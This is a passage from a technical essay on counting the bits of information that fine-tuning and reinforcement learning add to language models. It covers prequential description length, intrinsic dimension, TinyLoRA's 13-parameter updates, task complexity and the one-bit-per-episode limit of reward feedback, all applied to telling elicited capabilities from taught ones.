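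The coupon model explains the rise. While most concepts are still missing, a new example is likely to teach one that helps on later examples, and as the model learns more concepts, later examples use known ones more often. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79K examples, where K is the number of concepts, or 179 examples for the 100 concepts in the table. At that point the model has seen only 83% of the concepts, although Donoway and colleagues place the peak near complete coverage. Seeing all 100 takes about 519 examples on average.

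Elicitation looks different because one example can show the model which kind of reply the user wants to a question like "What is 2 + 2?" If the base model has eight equally likely replies to choose from, the first example adds 3 bits to EDL and later ones add none. EDL is 3 bits whether the data set has one example or a thousand, so EDL per example falls as the data set grows.

Real curves are less clear-cut. In the 1,000-label example, the quick learner's EDL is zero until the drop, because nothing has improved yet. It then reaches 0.9 bits per label at 20 labels and falls to 0.18 at 100 and 0.018 at 1,000. The slow learner's curve has the same shape, but it stays at zero until 600 labels, where it reaches 0.9. If the evaluator's smallest data set has 50 labels, the evaluator will miss the quick learner's rise and see only the fall. The two learners differ in how many bits they needed before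 the rise, so the evaluator should look at the size of the data sets as well as the direction of the curve.

An unfamiliar format can also make teaching look like elicitation. Suppose a new answer layout initially adds 20 bits per answer, and the model learns it steadily over 10 examples. Lacking the skill adds another 2 bits per answer, and the model needs 1,000 examples to learn it. EDL per example is then about 10 bits after 10 examples, 0.63 after 316 and 1.1 after 1,000. Anyone who stopped at 300 examples would see EDL per example falling steadily, although the model still had about 70% of the skill to learn. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens or teaching the format beforehand.

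Scoring only the answers works well for short labels but is riskier for worked solutions. If the model trains on the full solution and the evaluator scores only the last line, the earlier steps can teach the skill without adding any bits to the count. The total is then no longer an upper limit on what the data supplied. Teaching the layout beforehand, with content unrelated to the skill, avoids this problem.

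Rare skills are easy to miss in the average held-out loss. A rule that saves 1 bit per question on 2% of the questions lowers that average by only 0.02 bits. If the dangerous part of a chemistry data set is that small, the evaluator should calculate EDL for those questions separately.

### Experiments with language models

Donoway and colleagues summarize experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. Across the models and tasks, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation as the data set grew, while in teaching it rose first. *Bits That Count* reports the same kind of distinction for reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

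This correlation could have other causes, for example that the tasks labeled "teaching" were harder. The most persuasive experiment therefore changes only what the model knows beforehand. The experimenters first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured EDL on the target task. The pattern changed from teaching to elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

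In another control they shuffled the labels, so that each question was paired with another question's answer. EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts, because random labels take as many bits to encode at the end of training as at the beginning. With k equally likely answers, the prequential total and the amount subtracted from it are both n log₂ k bits. Blier and Ollivier had made a similar point with a variational code. On MNIST with random labels, the code was no shorter than a uniform one and the weights held no information. The control takes little enough compute to include in any evaluation. It also helps with the format problem, because shuffled answers keep their layout, so any remaining EDL probably comes from layout or from some answers being more common than others.

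### What distorts the measurement

A single run gives a noisy estimate of EDL, sometimes too noisy to use. Suppose the quick learner's 0.1 bit per label comes from being 98.7% sure of each answer and right 98.7% of the time. Most labels then take about 0.02 bits to encode, but the few it guesses wrong take more than 6 bits each. With 1,000 held-out labels, the error in the estimated loss is about 0.022 bits, which becomes 22 bits when multiplied by n. The training labels add a similar amount of noise, so an EDL of 18 bits would have an error of around 30 and couldn't be told apart from zero. The multiplication matters even more for long demonstrations. In a data set the size of s1's, with 4.7 million tokens, an error of 0.01 bits per token in the held-out loss changes EDL by 47,000 bits.

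A larger held-out set reduces the error, and so does averaging over several training sets. A better method comes from the proof that EDL is non-negative. On average, EDL equals the current model's held-out loss minus the final model's, summed over training steps. An evaluator can save copies of the model during the first pass, test them all on the same held-out examples and add up the differences. Using the same examples cancels most of the noise. In the 1,000-label case, the error shrinks from about 30 bits to less than half a bit.

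The order of the data also matters. If a set begins with 500 grammar questions and continues with 500 chemistry questions, the model encounters unfamiliar material twice, and the last examples have the most influence on what it retains. Shuffling removes such effects on average, and trying a few different shuffles shows how much variation remains. Donoway and colleagues advise using the same order, or an average over orders, when comparing experiments. If the developer arranged the examples from easy to hard, the evaluator may have to keep that order to reproduce the result. The order can then carry information too, up to log₂ 1000!, or about 8,500 bits, for 1,000 examples.

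Large blocks inflate the count because the model predicts a whole block before it learns from any of it. With blocks of 250 labels, the quick learner's first block takes 250 bits to encode, although 20 labels would have been enough to teach it. Its total rises from 118 to 325 bits and its EDL from 18 to 225. Smaller blocks reduce this inflation but require more retraining, and an exact prequential code would require retraining from scratch for every new example, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* points out.

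Blier and Ollivier instead retrained their MNIST networks after 8, 16, 32, 64 examples and so on. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step. Together, the runs take about twice as much compute as training once on the full set. With the MNIST schedule, the quick learner's EDL would be about 29 bits, much closer to 18. The slow learner's would be 900 bits instead of 540, because its last 488 labels would all fall into one block. Using finer blocks around the point where the loss drops would correct most of this error. Updating the model continuously, as ordinary fine-tuning does, takes even less compute, and the training log already contains the losses from the first pass.

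A low learning rate can slow down a model that would otherwise learn quickly. Donoway and colleagues compare two runs of gradient descent that differ only in that one uses a tenth of the other's learning rate. Both can reach the same final loss, but the slower run has a higher prequential total and hence a higher EDL. Many fine-tuning recipes make this worse by raising the learning rate gradually from zero, so the first blocks barely change the model. If the rate is too high, the loss may jump around instead of falling.

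The evaluator should try several learning rates and keep the run with the smallest L_preq. Each run gives a valid code, and telling Bob which of 32 settings to use adds only 5 bits. Choosing the run with the smallest EDL would be a mistake, because a model that learns nothing has an EDL of zero.

A large model may predict its first few examples badly even with a well-chosen learning rate, because it has enough capacity to overfit them. Blier and Ollivier observed this on CIFAR-10. Their best network predicted new labels better than chance after about 1,000 examples, but it needed 5,000 before its running total made up for the poor start. They solved the problem by switching, which encodes each block with whichever of several models predicts it best and adds the few extra bits needed to name the choice. This cut the code from 45,300 to 34,600 bits. Switching between copies of a single network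 trained for different lengths of time did almost as well, at 34,900 bits.

For fine-tuning, the candidates should include the frozen base model, so that the total can't exceed the base model's own total by more than the bits needed to record the choices. They can also include the base model with earlier examples in its prompt, since some models learn more from a few examples in a prompt than from a few training steps.

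Held-out data deal with the memorization of individual examples, but not with memorized facts that recur in the test. With Voita and Titov's random tags, for example, each word keeps the same tag everywhere, so a probe that memorizes the tags also does well on new sentences. EDL would correctly count this as learning, even though the tags aren't grammar. If the question is whether the model learned a general method, the held-out examples should require the method without sharing the facts, for instance by using different words or molecules. They should also exclude near-copies of training examples, which would make the held-out loss too low and EDL too high.

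None of these remedies guarantees that the learner is efficient. A better training method might always have needed fewer bits, so a large EDL doesn't prove that the data taught the skill. *Requential Coding* (2026) addresses a related weakness of prequential codes, which have to reproduce the exact training data even when the model learns little from it. A student model generates its own training samples, and a stronger teacher model picks the ones worth training on. The code records only the teacher's choices, so its length depends on neither the number of parameters nor the randomness of the text. This would help with long worked solutions, where wording accounts for most of the bits. But the student trains on its own samples instead of the developer's demonstrations, so the code length measures how briefly one can describe a similarly skilled model, not how much the demonstrations taught.

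## Finding the smallest change that produces the skill

An evaluator can also measure the change to the model instead of the training data. Alice and Bob again hold identical copies of the base model, and Alice has fine-tuned hers. This time she sends Bob only the changes to the weights. Everything fine-tuning taught her model about the skill must fit in that message.

If training adjusts d numbers and each takes b bits to store, the message has a length of

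U = d · b bits.

A change consisting of thirteen 16-bit numbers, for example, takes 208 bits. The size of the change in bits, U, can replace B, the description length of the training data, in the earlier argument. The base model must therefore already have held at least K − U of the K bits that the task requires.

Bob also has to know which numbers to change and how they enter the model. This adds nothing to the count if the developer fixed both before seeing any results, but searching over the options does add bits. Suppose a developer trains no parameters but adds random noise to the weights, using seed 1, seed 2 and so on, until a noisy model passes the test. If seed 1,000,000 is the first to work, d is zero, but Bob still needs about 20 bits to learn the seed. Picking the best of N adapter designs likewise adds up to log₂ N bits. Trying several learning rates adds nothing, because Alice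 sends the finished numbers and Bob doesn't repeat the training.

The evaluator can often lower U after training by rounding the numbers and testing the model again. If the thirteen numbers still work with 8 bits each, 104 bits are enough.

### Training along a few random directions

The usual way to find a small update is older than today's language models. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) to compare how hard different problems are for neural networks. They froze a network's starting weights and let training move them only along d random directions:

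θ = θ₀ + P v.

Here θ₀ is the list of D starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and v holds the d numbers that training can change. The team increased d until the network reached 90% of the score of an ordinarily trained one, and called the smallest d that did so the intrinsic dimension.

Their toy problem shows why a few random directions can be enough. It has 1,000 weights, of which the first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten requirements leave 990 independent directions in which a solution can move and remain a solution. Almost any random ten-dimensional slice meets this set of solutions, just as almost any straight line, extended far enough, meets the plane of the floor. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) gives a general definition based on the number of dimensions the solution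 set lacks. Ten dimensions take more than ten bits to specify, because each number needs some precision. If each needed 10 bits, the solution would take 100 bits.

On MNIST, a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 directions, or 24,000 bits at 32 bits per number. When Li and colleagues varied the network's width and depth, the number of weights changed by a factor of 24, but the number of directions needed, called the intrinsic dimension, changed by a factor of only 1.33. The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how much information a task requires. The 24,000 bits are also a loose upper limit, since Blier and Ollivier's prequential code took 4,100 bits for all the MNIST labels. A receiver who already has the images can decode the labels from those bits and end up with a more accurate classifier than the 750-direction network.

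Because these networks started from random weights, the update had to contain all their information about digits. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, started from pretrained language models instead. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, needed only 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of its fully fine-tuned score on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 on QQP, a similar test with pairs of questions. At 32 bits each, the updates take about 6,600 and 24,800 bits. MRPC has roughly 3,700 training examples with yes-or-no labels, so the labels limit what fine-tuning could have taught to about 3,700 bits, less than the size of the update. QQP has 363,000 examples, so the size of the update is the tighter limit there.

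The 90% threshold makes these results look somewhat better than they are, because it is 90% of full fine-tuning's whole score, including what a model would get by guessing. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% on a yes-or-no task, the threshold is 76.5%. Guessing already gets 50% when the two answers are equally common, so the small update needs only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's gain over guessing.

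A second experiment is more persuasive because it varied what the base model had learned. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained the smaller RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks at checkpoints during pretraining. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, even though pretraining never used data from those tasks. Each checkpoint had to reach 90% of the score it got from full fine-tuning, and those scores tended to rise, so later checkpoints generally met a higher target with a smaller update. We would expect this if an update has to supply only what the base model lacks.

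### From a hundred parameters to thirteen

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* applies the idea to newer models and measures how much of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one is closed by training only some parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of this gap, and closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits and 10,000 hold 160,000, so most of the bits go toward the second half of the improvement. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, and also for reasoning models.

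Choosing the parameters at random keeps the count accurate. If the experimenters had instead searched a 7-billion-parameter model for the 100 most useful parameters, they could have needed about 2,750 bits to tell Bob which ones they chose, more than for the values themselves.

The smallest updates so far come from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, is a reduced form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the weights frozen and trains a small addition to each layer. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama3-8B has about 3 million parameters. TinyLoRA gets below that in three steps:

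1. It breaks each layer's weight matrix W into directions ordered by strength, a standard procedure called singular value decomposition, and keeps only the strongest few (two in the main experiments).
2. It builds a small matrix that remixes these directions, as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices Pᵢ. The weights vᵢ in this sum are the only numbers that training can change.
3. It uses the same vᵢ in many layers.

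In symbols, the new weight matrix is

W′ = W + U_r Σ_r (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) V_rᵀ,

where U_r, Σ_r and V_r hold the directions and their strengths. Bob can compute them from the base model, so they add no bits.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the model's score from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, and to 95% by training 120. The 13 numbers take 208 bits, which is the information in about 170 tokens of worked solution at the 1.2 bits per token used earlier for reasoning traces. During training, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, or 90,000 attempts, and whatever it kept from the rewards had to fit into those 208 bits.

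Supervised training on worked answers did much worse at these sizes. It reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation forces a model to store the wording of the answers along with the method, whereas a reward carries few bits, nearly all of them about success. They add that the answers came from outside the model, and that supervised training on a model's own solutions might behave differently. Either way, an evaluator who had tried only supervised training would have overestimated how large an update the model needed.

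The gain on GSM8K may have little to do with arithmetic. For a second set of experiments, which trained on harder problems, Morris and colleagues took the untrained model's scores from an earlier paper, where it scored 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%. The weights were the same, so the 12-point difference must come from the prompt, the way of checking answers or some other test setting. A better prompt could therefore produce much of the 15-point gain from 208 bits. This fits the team's proposed explanation that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance toward longer answers.

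The harder tests left more room for improvement. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME, and the share of full fine-tuning's improvement that each update achieved.

| Trained numbers | Bits, at 16 per number | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share of full gain | Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.3 | 0% | 37.2 | 0% |
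| 13 | 208 | 50.1 | 66% | not listed | |
| 196 | 3,136 | 53.2 | 87% | 43.7 | 29% |
| 392 | 6,272 | 54.4 | 95% | 52.8 | 70% |
| 100,352 | 1.6 million | 54.6 | 96% | 55.0 | 80% |
| 7.6 billion (full) | 122 billion | 55.2 | 100% | 59.5 | 100% |

An update of 3,136 bits produced 87% of the full gain in one model and 29% in the other, so how well a small update works depends on the base model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If it did, some of Qwen's gain could come from memorized answers.

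The update itself can't hold many remembered answers. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, at most 2ᵏ different predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. With so few candidates, a high score on many training problems is unlikely to be luck. For k bits and n independently drawn problems, a standard bound says that with 95% probability the true pass rate is below the training pass rate by at most

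√((k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

With k = 208 and n = 7,500, this is about 10 percentage points. With 3 million 16-bit numbers, it would be far above 100 points, which guarantees nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain similar guarantees. They depend on the base model not having seen the problems, so they don't settle the question about Qwen's pretraining.

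### The shortest program for a task

An update to the weights is only one way to describe a change. A prompt can produce a skill without changing any weights, and so can a short program that retrains the model on a few stored examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all of these on one scale. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

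C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

If the program can use a model with weights θ for free, the complexity becomes C(T_δ | θ), which is usually much smaller. The difference,

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the idea that LIMA made popular becomes the claim that many complex tasks have very short programs once a pretrained model is available.

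No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so the team looked for programs that were short enough to be interesting. Some contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training data and the code to train on it, and others contained adapter weights at 16 bits each. The team wrote the programs in Python and didn't count its libraries toward their length.

On GSM8K, none of the three pretrained models scored above 29.6% without help. A 4,358-bit program raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Most of these bits probably don't encode anything about mathematics or French. Most of the shortest programs used prompts, and a script that loads a compressed prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. If these two programs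 used prompts, the prompts took up only about 650 and 290 bits.

Raising Olmo3-32B's score further, from 72.2% to 78.4%, took up to 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as many as the earlier gain. No single program length on such a curve separates elicitation from teaching, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose one. An evaluator has to set the required score first and then find how many bits are needed to reach it.

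The team also compared Olmo3-7B at different stages of training. With randomly initialized weights, it never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever the length of the program. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6% with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, the developer's own fine-tuning, programs longer than 10,000 bits brought hardly any improvement. Post-training had included GSM8K's training data, which may explain part of the change.

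A short program shows that the information is already in the model, but it could have got there at any earlier stage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already gone through post-training when TinyLoRA added its 13 numbers. To judge one fine-tuning run, an evaluator should measure from the checkpoint just before that run, since a later checkpoint may already contain what the run taught.

The experiments bound only the information that has to be added to the model. Nobody knows C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that solves word problems without a model, so nobody knows I(T_δ; θ) either. The measured lengths also leave out the effort of finding the program, which matters for dangerous skills. Finding the 13-number update took tens of thousands of scored attempts, but the finished update is only 26 bytes, small enough to send in a text message, and anyone who has it and the base model can apply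 it.

### How much a parameter can store

A parameter stored as a 16-bit number can hold at most 16 bits of information, but training rarely uses all of that capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much language models store by training models of different sizes on random sequences. Learning one random sequence doesn't help predict another, so a model that predicts its training sequences better than chance must have stored information about those particular sequences. The amount stored grew with the size of the data set until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

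Other setups give other values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained about 0.8 with random labels and a different family of models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found 2.00 bits per parameter for adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is a lower bound because the runs were short and the method ignored partly learned sequences.

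For a strict limit on how much information the TinyLoRA update can hold, the evaluator has to use its full storage size of 208 bits, or 16 bits for each of its 13 parameters. Multiplying 13 by 3.6 would give only 47 bits, but the per-parameter estimates are averages for models trained in a particular way, and a single 16-bit number can carry 16 bits. Alice could write a message into it, for example. The averages are more useful for large adapters, as a rough guide to how much ordinary training could have stored. At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-million-parameter adapter would hold about 6 million bits, compared with a strict limit of 48 million.

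Neither figure measures how much information the adapter received. Even a 3-million-parameter adapter would learn at most 10 bits on average from the ten yes-or-no labels discussed earlier, and the rest of its capacity would go unused. Donoway and colleagues divide the excess description length by the number of trained parameters to check whether the adapter's size limited what the model learned. An adapter with 18 bits of excess description length spread over 3 million parameters has plenty of unused capacity. Size becomes a limit when there is more data than the adapter can absorb, and *Bits That Count* reports that such capacity limits predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

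Percentages of a model's parameters are an especially poor guide to the size of a change. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training between 3% and 13% of the parameters. Even 3.1% of Qwen3-32B is about a billion parameters, or 16 billion bits at 16 bits each. An adapter of that size could hold a small library of chemistry textbooks, so its success isn't evidence that the skill was already latent in the model.

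### From a small update to a latent skill

We can infer from the 208-bit result that most of the information needed for the skill was already in the model. A model that solves varied word problems has to understand English, choose the right operations and carry them out. Nobody has measured how many bits this takes, but 208 are very unlikely to be enough. The results for a randomly initialized Olmo3-7B support this, since no program the team tried, long or short, could make up for the missing pretraining.

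The inference is weaker for a small but essential part of a skill. Suppose a model knows everything about making a certain compound except which of 1,000 catalysts to use. Identifying the catalyst takes about 10 bits, which would fit easily into a 208-bit update. Training that supplies the catalyst counts as teaching, even though the model already had almost all of the information, so a small update doesn't rule out teaching. The evaluator has to check whether the training data or rewards could have revealed the catalyst, and whether the model can name it when asked in other ways.

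A small update may also succeed for a reason unrelated to the skill, as the two baselines for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggest. Before concluding that a 208-bit update unlocked a model's reasoning, an evaluator should try to get the same score with a better prompt or a longer limit on answers. If a prompt works equally well, the skill was still latent, but the test the model failed was a poor measure of it. The bit count should also include anything else that helps the model at test time, including worked examples in the prompt and documents the model can look up.

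Failing to find a small update proves much less than finding one. Supervised training stopped at 84% with 120 numbers, although reinforcement learning found a better setting of 120 numbers. The random directions may also happen to be bad for a given skill. U is always the size of the smallest update found so far, and a better search could lower it.

### When the developer made a larger update

In practice, the developer has usually fine-tuned the whole model or a large adapter, and the evaluator finds a small update afterwards. Suppose full fine-tuning takes a 7-billion-parameter model to 95% on a test, and the evaluator gets the same base model to 91% with a 208-bit update. If the evaluation is meant to measure what someone could get out of the base model, the evaluator's result is enough, whatever the developer did. The evaluator also knows that the developer's run didn't need to teach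 the model much to reach 91%.

The full run may still have taught the model a lot even if a small update reaches the same score, because the two can reach it in different ways. The small update may have made the model work through each problem step by step using what it already knew, while the full run taught it formulas and solved examples that it now recalls. The full run may also have taught skills that the test doesn't cover.

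Evaluators can compare the two models question by question. If the model with the small update solves nearly everything the fully fine-tuned model solves, the questions that only the fully fine-tuned model gets right are the most likely to show what full fine-tuning taught. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, full fine-tuning reached 40.0% on AIME, while training only 100,352 parameters reached 30.0%. That gap is three problems out of 30, so it may be noise, but a persistent gap on a larger test would deserve attention. Evaluators can then test both models on unfamiliar facts or methods to check whether the larger update added knowledge that the smaller one did not.

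Another option is to train a small adapter to copy the developer's model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes adapters trained on only 100 problems to imitate the output probabilities of models that had been through reinforcement learning. The adapters matched those models' accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K in all four pairs of models tested. An adapter trained this way is closer to the update actually made than one found by an independent search would be, because it learns from the finished model's behavior. But the adapters had between 0.27% and 0.49% of the base model's parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that would be at least 19 million numbers, or 300 million bits. The adapters show that a smaller update was enough for the same accuracy, but they are far too large to show that the skill was latent.

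Bob can rebuild the larger update from its training data, so the evaluator can also describe the update by giving that data, which often takes far fewer bits than listing the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare the two for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. Even at 1 bit per parameter, its update would take 3 billion bits, while their whole GSM8K training set compressed to about 30 million. The data therefore usually give the tighter limit for an update that somebody has already made, even when a much smaller update could have produced the same score.

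## Counting the bits that reinforcement learning supplies

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks but no worked solutions. The model makes an attempt, called an episode, and a grader gives the attempt a reward. Training makes high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward attempts less likely. Since the model wrote all the text it trains on, the surprisal of that text mostly measures the model's own random choices. New information about the task has to come through the rewards, and a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit on average.

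### Why an episode supplies at most one bit

Suppose Alice has the answer key and trains a copy of the base model by reinforcement learning. Bob has the same base model, prompts and random seeds, so he can generate the same first batch of attempts. He lacks only the grades, which Alice can send him as one bit per attempt. He can then make the same update to the weights, generate the next batch, and continue until he has her finished model. A run of n episodes therefore takes at most n bits to describe, however long the attempts are.

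Alice needs fewer bits if most attempts pass or most fail. When a fraction p of them pass, the grades take about n · h(p) bits, where

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the entropy of one reward. She also needs up to log₂(n + 1) bits to tell Bob how many passed, which is negligible in a long run.

John Schulman derives the limit for a single episode in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, compute each update as

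G = S · Adv.

S is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the attempt more likely. The advantage, Adv, measures how much better the reward was than expected. S depends only on the model and its attempt, so anything the update contains about the reward rule R must come from the advantage:

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv).

An advantage with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with B possible values has at most log₂ B bits. If the model never succeeds, the advantage is always zero and the model learns nothing. Many training runs compare several attempts at the same problem, so a group in which every attempt fails has no effect. At a pass rate of 1%, every attempt fails in 92% of groups of eight.

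| Pass rate | Average bits per episode | Bits in a success | Bits in a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 | 0.014 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 0.0014 |

At a pass rate of 0.001, a success carries about 10 bits, but the model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts on average, and the 999 failures add only 1.4 bits in total.

Those 10 bits only identify which of roughly 1,000 attempts passed, no matter how long that attempt is. The earlier limit of log₂ N bits for picking the best of N attempts holds for the same reason, even if the developer fine-tunes on the chosen attempt as if it were a demonstration.

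When a model rarely succeeds, showing it the correct answer supplies much more information than a pass-or-fail reward. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, seeing that answer supplies 10 bits every time, nearly 900 times the average for the reward. The difference disappears when there are only two possible answers, because a model that learns its answer was wrong then knows the right one.

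### When information gets in by another route

Bob can reproduce the attempts only if they depend on nothing but the model and the random seeds. This holds when the model solves mathematics problems on its own, but not when it can search the web, read files or run code, because the attempts then include results from outside the model.

Suppose a model doesn't know a programming library, reads the manual during an episode, writes working code and gets a reward. Training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the correct function names. After enough episodes, the model may use the functions without opening the manual. It learned the names from the manual's text, since the rewards supplied only about a bit each. This can happen even if the developer never trains the model to predict the manual's text, because the model's own later tokens repeat parts of it.

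To include this information, an evaluator can treat the outside text as part of what Alice has to send and add its surprisal under the base model, counting repeated pages only once. The total may be far larger than the number of episodes. The evaluator also needs to count the prompts this way if their author put hints in them.

### From one episode to a whole run

In one of Schulman's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. If the average pass rate were 10%, the limit would be about 150,000 bits. Thinking Machines chose a Llama model because Qwen's pretraining included data that improved its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added.

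The same arithmetic gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each. This is slightly less than the 5.6 million bits estimated earlier for s1's 1,000 written-out solutions. The s1 data set, usually described as tiny, could therefore have carried as much information as millions of episodes of reinforcement learning.

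Schulman used the estimate to predict how large an adapter reinforcement learning needs. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter, with 3 million parameters, has more than enough room for 320,000 bits, so it should do as well as full fine-tuning, and it did, within the noise of the experiment. In supervised training on large data sets, small adapters fell behind once they seemed to run out of capacity. The reinforcement learning result fits the one-bit estimate but is a weak test of it, because the adapter had room for several times as much information. The 13-number update described earlier is stronger evidence that a model can improve while keeping very little of the information the rewards supply.

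The answer key gives a second limit, which is sometimes lower. If the grader only checks whether the final answer matches the key, Alice can send Bob the key instead of the rewards, and he can grade every attempt himself. If the MATH answers have an average surprisal of 10 bits under the base model, a key for 10,000 problems takes 100,000 bits, less than a third of Schulman's figure. More attempts at the same problems don't raise this limit.

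Other estimates divide the information by the length of the attempts or by the training time. Toby Ord does both in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Ord estimates that in pretraining, each token can supply up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning episode of more than 10,000 tokens supplies at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that long software tasks take a million tokens per episode. He concludes that switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

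These ratios matter more to a company deciding how to spend its computing budget than to someone judging where a skill came from, who needs the total number of bits the rewards supply. Making every attempt ten times longer cuts the bits per token to a tenth and makes training cost more, but the total stays the same.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits, and that a bit about success may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* develops the second point in reply to Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It argues that reinforcement learning works because its few bits all concern the task, whereas most of the bits in ordinary text concern something else. Those few bits are enough when the required change is only a few bits away from the base model, but they could never teach a language from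 scratch. The essay agrees with Patel that pretraining must first raise the pass rate to a workable level. Developers often add a stage of "mid-training" on text that resembles the target task, which raises the pass rate and leaves fewer bits for the rewards to supply.

The essay also calls it puzzling that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning learns from every token. Counting bits partly explains this. The model produced the tokens itself, so the only new information is which attempts passed. Both methods receive the same few bits, and reinforcement learning seems to make better use of them.

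### Feedback that carries more than a bit

A reward with more levels can carry more information. If the reward is the number of tests a program passes out of ten, there are eleven possible scores, so it can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

Rewards for individual steps raise the limit further. A grader who marks each of 20 steps right or wrong can supply up to 20 bits per attempt. Such rewards also make a solution much easier to find. Suppose a model has to find a six-digit code, which contains about 20 bits. If the feedback is only whether the whole code is correct, the model needs about 500,000 guesses on average. Feedback on each digit supplies the same 20 bits in at most ten guesses, because the model can try a new value in every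 position at once.

Written feedback can carry as many bits as a short demonstration. A comment such as "your function fails when the list is empty, so check its length first" might have 15 tokens and, at 2 bits per token, a surprisal of 30 bits. The comment affects training only if the developer trains the model on it or on attempts the model makes after reading it. A comment that the training procedure reduces to "fail" supplies at most one bit. Schulman similarly limits the one-bit estimate to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also learns to predict what it will observe could get much more information from each episode.

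The densest feedback comes from a second model that grades every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by Kevin Lu, describes how this works:

1. The student model writes an attempt.
2. A teacher model reads it and computes the probability that it would have given to each token.
3. Each token receives a score equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
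4. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.005, the score is −log₂ 100, or about −6.6 bits. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

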